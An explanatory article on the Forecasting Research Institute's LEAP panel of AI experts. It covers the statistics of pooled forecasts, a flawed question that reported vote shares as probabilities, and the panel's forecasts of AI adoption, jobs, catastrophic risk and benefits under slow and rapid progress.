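The pooled distribution combines all the experts' probability distributions into one. To draw a value from it, one picks an expert at random, with higher-weighted experts more likely to be chosen, and then draws an outcome from that expert's distribution. Many such draws give the range of outcomes the panel considers possible.

Statisticians can split the variance of such a distribution into two parts with a formula called the law of total variance:

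Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | expert)] + Var(E[Y | expert])

Y is the outcome, here the share of work hours. The first term is the variance of each expert's own beliefs, averaged over the experts, and measures how unsure they are individually. The second term measures how much the experts disagree, using the spread of their individual expected values for Y.

For example, one expert might expect 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their individual variances are 25 and 225, which average 125 if the experts have equal weight. Each expectation is 10 points from the joint average of 20%, so the variance between the experts is 100. The total variance is 125 + 100 = 225, which gives a pooled standard deviation of 15 points. Individual uncertainty accounts for 56% of the total variance (125 out of 225) and disagreement for the other 44%.

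LEAP's result for work hours in 2030 is similar. The pooled standard deviation is 22 points, so the variance is 484. Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of that variance (about 257) to uncertainty within experts and 47% (about 227) to disagreement between them. The corresponding standard deviations are about 16 points for a typical expert's uncertainty and about 15 for the spread of experts' expectations. These don't sum to 22 because only the variances add.

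The panel was much more certain about the near future. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025 and 13 for 2027. Each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts both grew at later dates, but disagreement grew faster, so the share of variance within experts fell from 65% at the first date to 53% at the last.

Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from uncertainty within experts' own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. This suggests that the debate about AI is not mainly a disagreement between people who are each confident. Even if a government knew which expert to believe, about half of the variance would remain on average, because that expert would also be uncertain.

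The exact split depends on assumptions about beliefs that LEAP did not ask about, because the 25th and 75th percentiles enclose only the middle half of each expert's probability. To estimate the rest, the team fits a smooth curve to each expert's three answers. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with only one limit, such as dollars invested. Each curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it may not pass through all three answers.

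Variance is especially sensitive to the extremes, where the values come entirely from the chosen curve. For example, a bell curve and a flat distribution can have the same 25th and 75th percentiles, but the bell curve's variance is about 65% larger because of its long tails. A different curve could easily have moved the 49/51 split by several points in either direction. It is safe to conclude that uncertainty and disagreement are both large, but not that disagreement is slightly larger.

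The pooled distribution also may not be the panel's best forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that such a pool can be badly calibrated even when every member is well calibrated, meaning that events a member gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The pool tends to be too wide because it adds the members' disagreements to ranges that already allowed for their uncertainty.

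### Questions the panel will settle itself

LEAP uses panel-resolved questions for matters that no statistical agency will report on, such as whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. The panelists themselves decide the answers at a later date. The first three waves had three of these questions, on AI's cognitive limitations, barriers to its adoption and general progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a 2026 question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence that also depends on the panel's later judgement.

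The question on general progress describes three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. Each description covers what AI can do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

- **Slow progress:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly and with occasional help.
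- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid progress:** No freelance software engineer can outperform AI, a single AI agent can write a novel worthy of a major prize, and automated researchers can finish years of work in days, weeks or months.

Panelists forecast what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. The institute plans to ask the panel to choose in December 2030 and use the vote shares as the correct answers.

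The makeup of the voting panel is uncertain. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry staff and 35% policy researchers, but the actual share of computer scientists was only 22%. The criteria provide for recruiting a new panel with the original proportions if the mix changes "significantly", but do not define that word. The panel's makeup may make little difference, since the four groups have given similar forecasts so far.

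The average forecast was that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The team used averages here because three medians might not add up to 100%. But the first published version of the paper presented these figures as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

### How a share of votes became a probability

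An expected share of the vote differs from the probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 52% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway, since people will judge the same technology differently. Squared error rewards her for giving the average of these two results:

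0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%

Her answer happens to be close to her probability of 20%. Another expert might also think the chance is 20%, but expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 30% to choose it otherwise. His best answer would be 42%, which differs from hers only because he expects the panel to vote differently. A vote share equals a probability only if everyone will choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody will choose it otherwise.

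An average answer of 23% can imply very different chances of rapid progress, depending on how the experts expect the panel to vote. If they all shared the first expert's view of the panel, the implied chance would be 19%. If they expected a vote of 90% with rapid progress and 20% without it, the implied chance would be only 4%. With votes of 60% and 5%, it would be 33%.

The most detailed critique came from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where members of that movement discuss research. Another user, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed the problem first. According to titotal, the team had mixed up three questions:

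- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The body of the paper described the first question, a footnote described the second, and panelists actually received the third. In titotal's example, an expert who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel is slightly biased towards choosing "rapid", should answer 36% to the second question. For the third, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't, and puts the best answer at about 35%, though those numbers give about 37%. With either figure, the same belief leads to clearly different answers depending on the question.

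Panelists may well have been confused too. The question ran to about three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what to forecast. One respondent, David Mathers, whom titotal describes as a superforecaster, said he had misread it. If others did the same, the 23% mixes vote forecasts and plain probabilities in unknown proportions.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the paper. In the revised text, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version, with the old claim, are still online. The new description is accurate, but it does not show which question each panelist had in mind. The 23% is best treated as a rough sign that experts consider rapid progress a serious possibility but not the most likely outcome.

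Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, defended the design. He argued that if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, asking him how his colleagues will vote separates his stubbornness from his forecast of the panel, and lets the team later reward him for accuracy. titotal accepted that scoreable questions are valuable but argued that one number cannot separate a forecaster's view of AI progress from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. Karger also argued that the mistake has little effect on the paper's five main findings because each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal largely agreed, since the mistake concerned one question out of 18, but noted that only a handful of the others were about AI progress in general, the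 topic whose results readers are most likely to quote.

Bouchard also objected that the scenarios offer no option for less progress than "slow", even though that scenario includes household robots that many forecasters would not expect by 2030. An expert who thinks AI will barely improve can express that belief only by favouring "slow". The first version of the paper added to the confusion by describing the slow scenario as a plateau close to current abilities, although the scenario's text describes several advances on 2025.

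To fix this, titotal suggests asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and then how they expect the panel to vote. The first answer would show what they believe about AI, but only the second could be scored objectively. Readers could compare the two to see how far experts trust the panel's eventual verdict. The change would lengthen the survey, in which this question already took up several pages.

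## What the panel expects of AI by 2030 and 2040

The median LEAP expert expects AI to spread widely by 2030 but to change the economy only modestly by then. Most of these forecasts date from 2025. The first wave ran in the summer, the second ran from 18 August to 15 September, and the third ended before Murphy and colleagues published the results on 10 November. A fourth wave, on AI research and the companies doing it, closed on 20 December. In early 2026 the panel answered questions on security and geopolitics, the economy and robotics, and later on risks and benefits. The 2025 answers predate all the models released in 2026, so some panelists would probably answer differently today.

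### Adoption, spending and science

The table gives the median expert's forecasts from the first three waves. Ranges in brackets show the middle half of the experts' central forecasts.

| Question | Wave | Starting point | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 1 | 0.27% (late 2024) | 20% (10–40%) | – |
| Share of US electricity used to train and run AI | 2 | 1% | 7% | 12% (8–20%) |
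| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 2 | – | 5% | 25% (10–50%) |
| Chance that AI has solved, or substantially helped to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 2 | – | 20% (10–50%) | 60% (30–81%) |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that involve AI | 2 | 3% (2022) | about 30% (15–50%) | – |
| Global private investment in AI | 3 | $130 billion (2024) | $260 billion | – |
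| Share of adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support | 3 | 6% | 15% | 30% |

The panel expects growth at different times in different areas. The median expert expected AI's share of electricity to reach 4% by 2027 and then grow more slowly. The median forecast for AI-discovered drugs was only 1.6% of new-drug sales in 2027, with most of the growth coming after 2030. The median chance given to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem was 10% by 2027, and it also rose mainly in the 2030s.

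The median expert made a bold forecast for driverless taxis, expecting their share of trips to roughly double every year for six years. Doubling every year from the end of 2024 would bring that share to about 17% at the end of 2030.

The electricity forecast is harder to interpret. One panelist cited a Boston Consulting Group projection that data centres of all kinds would use 7.5% of electricity in 2030, and the median expert forecast almost as large a share for AI alone. The experts may have expected far more growth than the consultants did, or some may have started from published figures for all data centres and not reduced them enough to get AI's share, which the same panelist put at only 15% of global data-centre demand in 2024.

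The investment figure comes from Our World in Data, a statistics website, which warns that its series leaves out listed companies' internal research and the cost of building data centres, among other things. A doubling between 2024 and 2030 would mean growth of about 12% a year in the deals the series counts. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the total would be $175 billion or less and the same chance that it would be $400 billion or more.

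In the panel's tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, panelists forecast how much money the average American chatbot user would want in return for giving up AI for a month in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both said about $450, or $5,400 a year. Panelists noted that a few heavy users who would demand very large sums pull up this average. In experiments in 2019, the corresponding yearly values were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps, though the methods differed too much for a strict comparison.

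### Jobs, companies and economic growth

In the first wave, the median expert forecast 2% more white-collar jobs in the US at the end of 2030 than at the start of 2025. The middle half of the forecasts ran from a 4% fall to a 5% rise. If the recent trend continued, the increase would be 6.8%. The team did not ask how much of the change AI would cause, so the gap between 2% and 6.8% is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

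The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a more specific question on hiring from the fourth wave, about the share of new hires at the 15 leading technology companies who have no more than a year of experience. That share was about 7%, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023, and the median expert expected it to be only 7.8% at the end of 2040. Some panelists blamed AI, which they thought would let companies manage with mid-level staff and contractors. Others cited the wider economy.

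Some experts believe that AI systems will speed up the development of better AI systems, and that this will lead to an explosion in capabilities. The institute chose the wave's questions to learn about this mechanism. If capabilities did explode, a few people with AI tools might soon do the work of thousands, and companies would become worth far more per employee. The median expert forecast a modest rise in the value of top AI companies, from $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025 to $20 million at the end of 2030, or about 7% a year, and to $32 million by the end of 2040.

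The measure is indirect, because company values also depend on investors' moods. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the ratio would be $21 million or more in 2026, and an equal chance that it would be $13 million or less. Two panelists could forecast the same valuation for opposite reasons, since some thought high valuations were a bubble while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without extra staff.

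The median expert also expected at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees to be worth $10 billion each in 2032, with a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The median expert expected the total capacity of data centres of at least 100 megawatts to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which is well within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts.

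The institute studied economic growth separately from LEAP in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), in which economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public all answered the same questions. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected US economic output to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. After ten years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2.0% would make the economy about 5% larger, which is a sizeable gain by the standards of economic policy but small compared with talk of a new industrial revolution. The same respondents expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so doubts about the technology do not explain their modest growth forecasts. They also expected only a small fall in the share of people who work or look for work, in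 line with the ageing of the population.

### Security and government

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute defined a major harm event as one that AI causes and that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If one does happen, both groups thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% by this 50% gives a 31% chance by 2035, a rough figure because different people supplied the two numbers.

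These probabilities are high partly because a single deadly accident caused by an AI error could meet the threshold. The panelists thought cyberattacks and faults in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. They could give these probabilities and still think the global catastrophes that dominate arguments about AI risk are much less likely.

Panelists also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would first block the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that models had become dangerous enough to restrict. Those who expected later action thought such restraint by companies would make government orders unnecessary, and that governments tend to regulate products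 after release.

Two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under the resolution criteria, this did not count as blocking a release because Anthropic had already released both models, though a politician might see little difference between blocking a release and withdrawing a model a few days later.

The median expert expected little change through 2040 in how many of the world's ten largest economies are authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm that rates countries' democracies, currently counts two, China and Russia.

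### Why forecasters disagree

The written explanations show that some panelists disagree about the technology and others about what the questions mean. Both happened with the Millennium Prize question, asked in August and September 2025. A tenth of the experts gave AI at least a 95% chance of success by 2040, and another tenth gave it a 10% chance or less.

Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and expected to finish within a year and a half. These panelists also noted that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof.

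Panelists with low forecasts replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while people have spent whole careers on Millennium problems without success. Many thought current systems could apply existing ideas but would not invent the new concepts that a solution needs. They also observed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

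Other disagreements in the same explanations had little to do with AI's abilities. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which led several panelists to give low forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Someone could expect AI to produce a correct proof in 2029 and still give a low probability for 2030. Panelists also read "substantially assist" differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any real acceleration of human work, while one with a low forecast stressed that the criteria required a contribution that people probably could not have made without AI.

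Panelists also interpreted the drug discovery question differently. Murphy and colleagues describe it as covering drugs found with AI methods available after 2022. But one expert assumed that earlier machine-learning tools would count too, and another panelist wondered whether standard statistical methods did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panelists with high forecasts mostly chose the broad reading. Different definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between forecasts of 10% and 50% for 2040.

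Panelists also disagreed about medicine. Those with high forecasts noted that AI-discovered drugs had done unusually well in the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. Sceptics replied that these drugs had done no better than others in the second stage, and that a drug usually takes more than ten years to win approval, which leaves little time for AI to have an effect before 2030. A few panelists thought one or two very successful drugs could decide the result, because a small number of products bring in much of the industry's revenue. Others expected AI to produce treatments for rare diseases, which would add many drugs but few sales.

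The panelists mostly agreed on what the question about driverless taxis meant. High forecasters thought that Waymo, the leading US operator, would keep more than doubling its service each year, and that each new trip would supply data to make the cars safer. Low forecasters remembered the industry's years of broken promises. They also argued that a company has to adapt its cars to each city, sometimes junction by junction, so success in Phoenix would not carry over easily to Boston. The two groups disagree about whether expansion gets easier or harder with scale, and the number of cities added each year should help settle this.

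### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Experts usually predicted faster progress than the public. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three waves, using only questions where a higher number clearly meant either more progress or less. The public expected significantly less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and significantly more in 21%. The groups did not differ significantly in the remaining 9%.

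The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because each date and percentile counts as a separate forecast. Drug discovery accounts for nine of the forecasts and driverless taxis for six. The 71% therefore does not represent dozens of independent findings, and a few questions with many dates can strongly affect it.

Many of the differences are also small. Murphy and colleagues measure them with Cliff's δ, which compares randomly drawn pairs of one expert and one member of the public. It is the share of pairs in which the expert gives the higher forecast minus the share in which the member of the public does. It averaged 0.16 across the questions, with experts expecting more progress. If there were no ties, the expert would expect more progress in 58% of pairs. For driverless taxis in 2030, where the median expert said 20% and the median member of the public 12%, the expert would give the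 higher number in 63% of pairs.

The public's lower forecasts do not seem to come from carelessness. Among members of the public, neither those who had forecast accurately in earlier studies nor those who had not consistently expected more progress. The public's forecasts were also sometimes higher than the experts'. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 2.5% of new-drug sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6% (p < .001), though for 2040 it expected 15%, compared with the experts' 25% (p < .001). The public also expected slightly more panelists to choose the "rapid" scenario for 2030 than the experts did, though many people may have misunderstood that question.

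Superforecasters were closer to the experts. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of 68 cases, with less progress expected in 26% and more in 4%. The largest disagreements went in both directions. The median superforecaster gave 8% for driverless taxis in 2030, less than half the experts' figure (p < .001), and 45% for AI-discovered drugs in 2040, nearly double the experts' 25% (p < .01). In the fourth wave, superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts of large data centres in 2030, not significantly different from the experts' 92.

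Sample size explains part of the contrast between the superforecasters and the public. The second wave had 1,022 members of the public but only 58 superforecasters, and small differences are easier to detect with a larger group. On drug discovery, one forecast had a δ of 0.14 between experts and the public, which was highly significant (p < .001). Another had a δ of the same size between experts and superforecasters, which was not significant (p = .084). Superforecasters and experts can therefore be "statistically indistinguishable" and still have given different answers. The tests also use unweighted data, whereas the medians are weighted.

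Experts expect AI to have larger effects than the public does, both good and bad. In the ninth wave, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance of a major harm event by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the US over the next twenty years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected it to be positive. Experts were also much more likely than the public to think that AI would make people better at solving problems (72.7% compared with 48.6%), but about two-thirds of both groups thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

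Murphy and colleagues say the close agreement between the four groups of experts casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptics and company employees are enthusiasts. The finding is based on 408 comparisons, which come from comparing six pairs of groups on the same 68 forecasts, so it counts the same forecasts repeatedly, as the comparison with the public does. Even so, field of expertise seems to explain little of the wide disagreement within the panel.

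### Experts and the heads of AI companies

Murphy and colleagues conclude that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders of the top AI companies do, though they concede that the leaders' claims cannot be compared directly with LEAP's questions. The table pairs each claim they quote with the closest forecast from the first three waves.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Closest LEAP forecast |
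|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI will almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 | On average, experts expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" progress for the end of 2030 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything | The same |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term | The same |
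| Anthropic, March 2025 | By 2027, AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | 20% chance that AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | 2% growth in white-collar jobs by the end of 2030 |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI may arrive in five to ten years, possibly nearer five | The same 23% |
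| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe ten times faster | On average, a 32% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match that of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution |
| Musk, August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030 | The same 2% |

Musk's prediction that all jobs will disappear by 2030 contradicts the panel's expectation that white-collar employment will grow. Amodei's prediction that AI will beat almost everyone at almost everything by 2027 is also hard to reconcile with the panel's forecasts, since the average expert expects most colleagues to reject the "rapid" scenario as a description of AI in 2030. That scenario doesn't match Amodei's words exactly, but it is similar enough to compare.

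The comparison on unemployment is weaker. Amodei said that AI *could* raise unemployment to that level, while the panel's 2% growth is a central forecast. An expert could make that forecast and still think a severe fall in employment possible. Amodei's figure also covers all workers who cannot find a job, while the panel's counts white-collar jobs.

The mathematics comparison is even weaker, because living Nobel Prize winners have not solved the six remaining Millennium problems. An AI system could therefore match the prize winners without solving the problems. Millions of copies working together might do better, but Anthropic's statement does not settle whether they would, and Murphy and colleagues accept that its implications are unclear.

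Hassabis expects AGI later than the other leaders do. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, describes the leaders as predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, but his estimate of five to ten years from August 2025 means 2030 to 2035. Someone who shared his view could reasonably expect most of the panel to choose "moderate" at the end of 2030. His remark about the Industrial Revolution goes well beyond the average expert's forecast for 2040, but he gave no date for it.

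A question from the eighth wave tests the claims about AGI better, because it included a written definition and asked for a date. The median expert answered 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. That is much later than Altman or Hassabis suggested, although the definition was demanding and the executives may have had an easier one in mind. The median expert appears to expect slower progress than all four men, but the 2025 evidence showed this only for Musk and probably Amodei.

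The panelists' explanations suggest that many doubted that the rest of the economy could change quickly. One argued that even a surprisingly capable AI would run into obstacles that outsiders do not see, because every job looks easy to people who don't do it. Another compared the economy to a shipping route, where a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost far more if the world's ships carried far more cargo. Similarly, if AI sped up most of a company's work, the few steps it could not do would hold back everything else.

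## Forecasts that depend on how fast AI progresses

Many of LEAP's questions in 2026 start from an assumption about AI. Panelists suppose, for example, that AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and then forecast economic growth or the risk of a catastrophe in that world. This is a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast covers all the possibilities at once, and one person's forecasts of the two kinds should fit together. Suppose a panelist gives slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and thinks some disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the first case, 2% in the second and 5% in the third. Her unconditional probability should be

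0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.3%.

The scenarios resemble the three from the panel's first wave, which range from AI as a capable assistant to AI that matches or surpasses the best people. All three describe AI in 2030 but don't specify what happens afterwards, so a panelist making a forecast for 2100 under slow progress can still assume that AI overtakes people in 2035.

Conditional questions help show why panelists disagree. Two panelists may give different growth forecasts because one expects much better AI than the other, or because they disagree about what the same AI would do to the economy. Readers can't tell which from the unconditional forecasts alone.

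### Why the gap between scenarios is not the effect of faster AI

The difference between the rapid-progress and slow-progress forecasts is not a reliable measure of the effect of faster AI, because whatever makes rapid progress more likely may also affect the outcome being forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates this with an election. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes even if their victory would not harm the economy, because a bad economy in 2026 would help them win and would also last into 2027.

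The same thing can happen with AI. Imagine a forecaster who thinks the leading governments are equally likely to race each other or to cooperate, and who holds these beliefs:

| | If governments race | If governments cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a catastrophe, however fast AI progresses | 8% | 2% |

Rapid progress is four times as likely with a race as without one. If he assumes rapid progress, he should therefore put the chance of a race at 80%, which makes his probability of a catastrophe 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%. If he assumes slower progress, the chance of a race is 40% and his probability of a catastrophe is 4.4%. His forecast is about 50% higher under rapid progress, even though he believes that speed itself has no effect on the risk of a catastrophe.

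The gap can also be too small. If governments hold AI back whenever it looks dangerous, rapid progress will happen mainly in worlds where AI has turned out to be fairly safe. The forecasts would then understate the danger of speeding AI up in a world where it is less safe.

One remedy is to include the other causes in the condition. The forecaster above could give separate answers for a race and for cooperation, and in each case his forecast would be the same however fast AI progressed. But ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel. As Astral Codex Ten notes, an AI forecaster could go through them all, though nobody yet knows how well this would work. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

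### Catastrophes and smaller harms

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a conditional question about global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. The table shows the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The conditional figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the wave, and the unconditional ones from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

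| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% |

The institute describes the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ by a factor of more than twelve. A larger ratio for 2030 makes sense because the scenarios describe AI in that year, and slow progress until then still leaves decades for AI to become dangerous.

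The unconditional figures fit this reading. In February 2026, the median LEAP expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, according to an appendix to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Multiplying that by the 1% risk in the rapid scenario gives 0.2 percentage points, or two-thirds of the overall 0.3% risk by 2030. The same calculation for 2100 gives 2 of the 5 percentage points, so most of the risk by 2100 would come from worlds in which AI has not reached the rapid scenario by 2030. The calculation is rough because medians from different people may not be consistent with each other, as one person's forecasts should be.

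Panelists with high forecasts and those with low forecasts agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow that large. Some thought smaller disasters would come first and lead governments to impose protective rules.

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050, about thirty times the unconditional chance of a catastrophe by then. That gap is plausible because 50 deaths are enough for a major harm event and 800 million for a catastrophe. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if it happens, will come by 2031, so warnings may arrive early. The panel also gave even odds that a major government would block a release by 2030, and some who expected early action pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in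 August 2026. These forecasts don't show that a warning would produce rules strong enough to prevent something worse.

The threshold for "catastrophic" matters just as much when comparing studies. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The summary post *Prioritizing risks from AI* explains that a financial loss of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic.

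Panelists also estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, rising to 15% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly. Subtracting the AI figures for 2100 leaves about 5 percentage points for all other causes, with or without rapid progress. The median expert does not seem to expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes, such as natural pandemics, much less likely.

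The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each panelist. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. The disagreement is partly about which cause to assign. If a false warning from AI starts a nuclear war, one panelist may blame AI and another may blame nuclear weapons.

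Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the panel forecast little change in the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies. Under rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that the number would rise from two to at least four by 2040, which would require two of today's eight democracies in that group to become authoritarian. They gave a 5% chance of five or more. Panelists with high forecasts argued that AI strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

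### A clue in the cybercrime forecasts

A scenario can convey information about more than future technology, as the wave's question on cybercrime shows. Panelists forecast the losses from cyber-enabled crime that people would report to the FBI. Reported losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
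| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion, although more than a third of the year had passed when the survey opened. Rapid progress over the following months could explain some of that gap. But some panelists may also have reasoned that if AI will reach the rapid scenario by 2030, it must already be more useful to criminals than it appears. If so, part of the gap reflects what they inferred about present AI rather than the effect of future progress.

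The median expert expects losses in 2031 to be 52% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. The rapid forecast implies growth of about 22% a year from 2025, and the slow forecast about 14%. Both are below the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach at least $93 billion in 2031. Many expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive the increase.

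### Health, wealth and happiness

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the possible benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these forecasts from the median expert:

| Outcome | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

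Deaths from the three diseases would fall by about 34% under slow progress and 80% under rapid progress. US life expectancy would rise by about 16 years in the rapid scenario, compared with the 13 years it gained between 1946 and 2023. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer disease deaths under rapid progress, though their forecasts differed less between the scenarios.

Many panelists doubted that new drugs would be the main reason for fewer deaths in the near term, because people die of these diseases mostly where health systems are weak and incomes are low. Several thought AI could help by reducing poverty. Some expected life expectancy to rise most among richer Americans. Others noted that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans, so US life expectancy could rise a good deal just by catching up.

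Under rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The forecast for emerging and developing economies is close to 6%. These economies grew by 4.4% in 2025 and by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s, so AI would raise their growth by less, though they would still grow faster than advanced economies. Some panelists feared that AI would stop workers from moving out of low-productivity jobs into more productive ones, the usual route out of poverty, and that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10% in advanced economies and at least 11% in the others.

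Experts and superforecasters expected that if AI progressed rapidly, the average American chatbot user would want $1,500 to give up AI for a month in 2030, more than three times their forecast for 2026. But they expected almost no change in how people rate their own lives. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6 in every scenario. Panelists pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely moved the average. Some expected the gains to go to only a few people, or feared that AI would leave many without a sense of purpose.

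The forecasts of benefits and of catastrophes come from different waves, so they don't form a single picture of a rapid-progress world. A median life expectancy of 95 describes a middling outcome, so a person can expect it and also think there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills hundreds of millions of people first.

### What economists expect from each scenario

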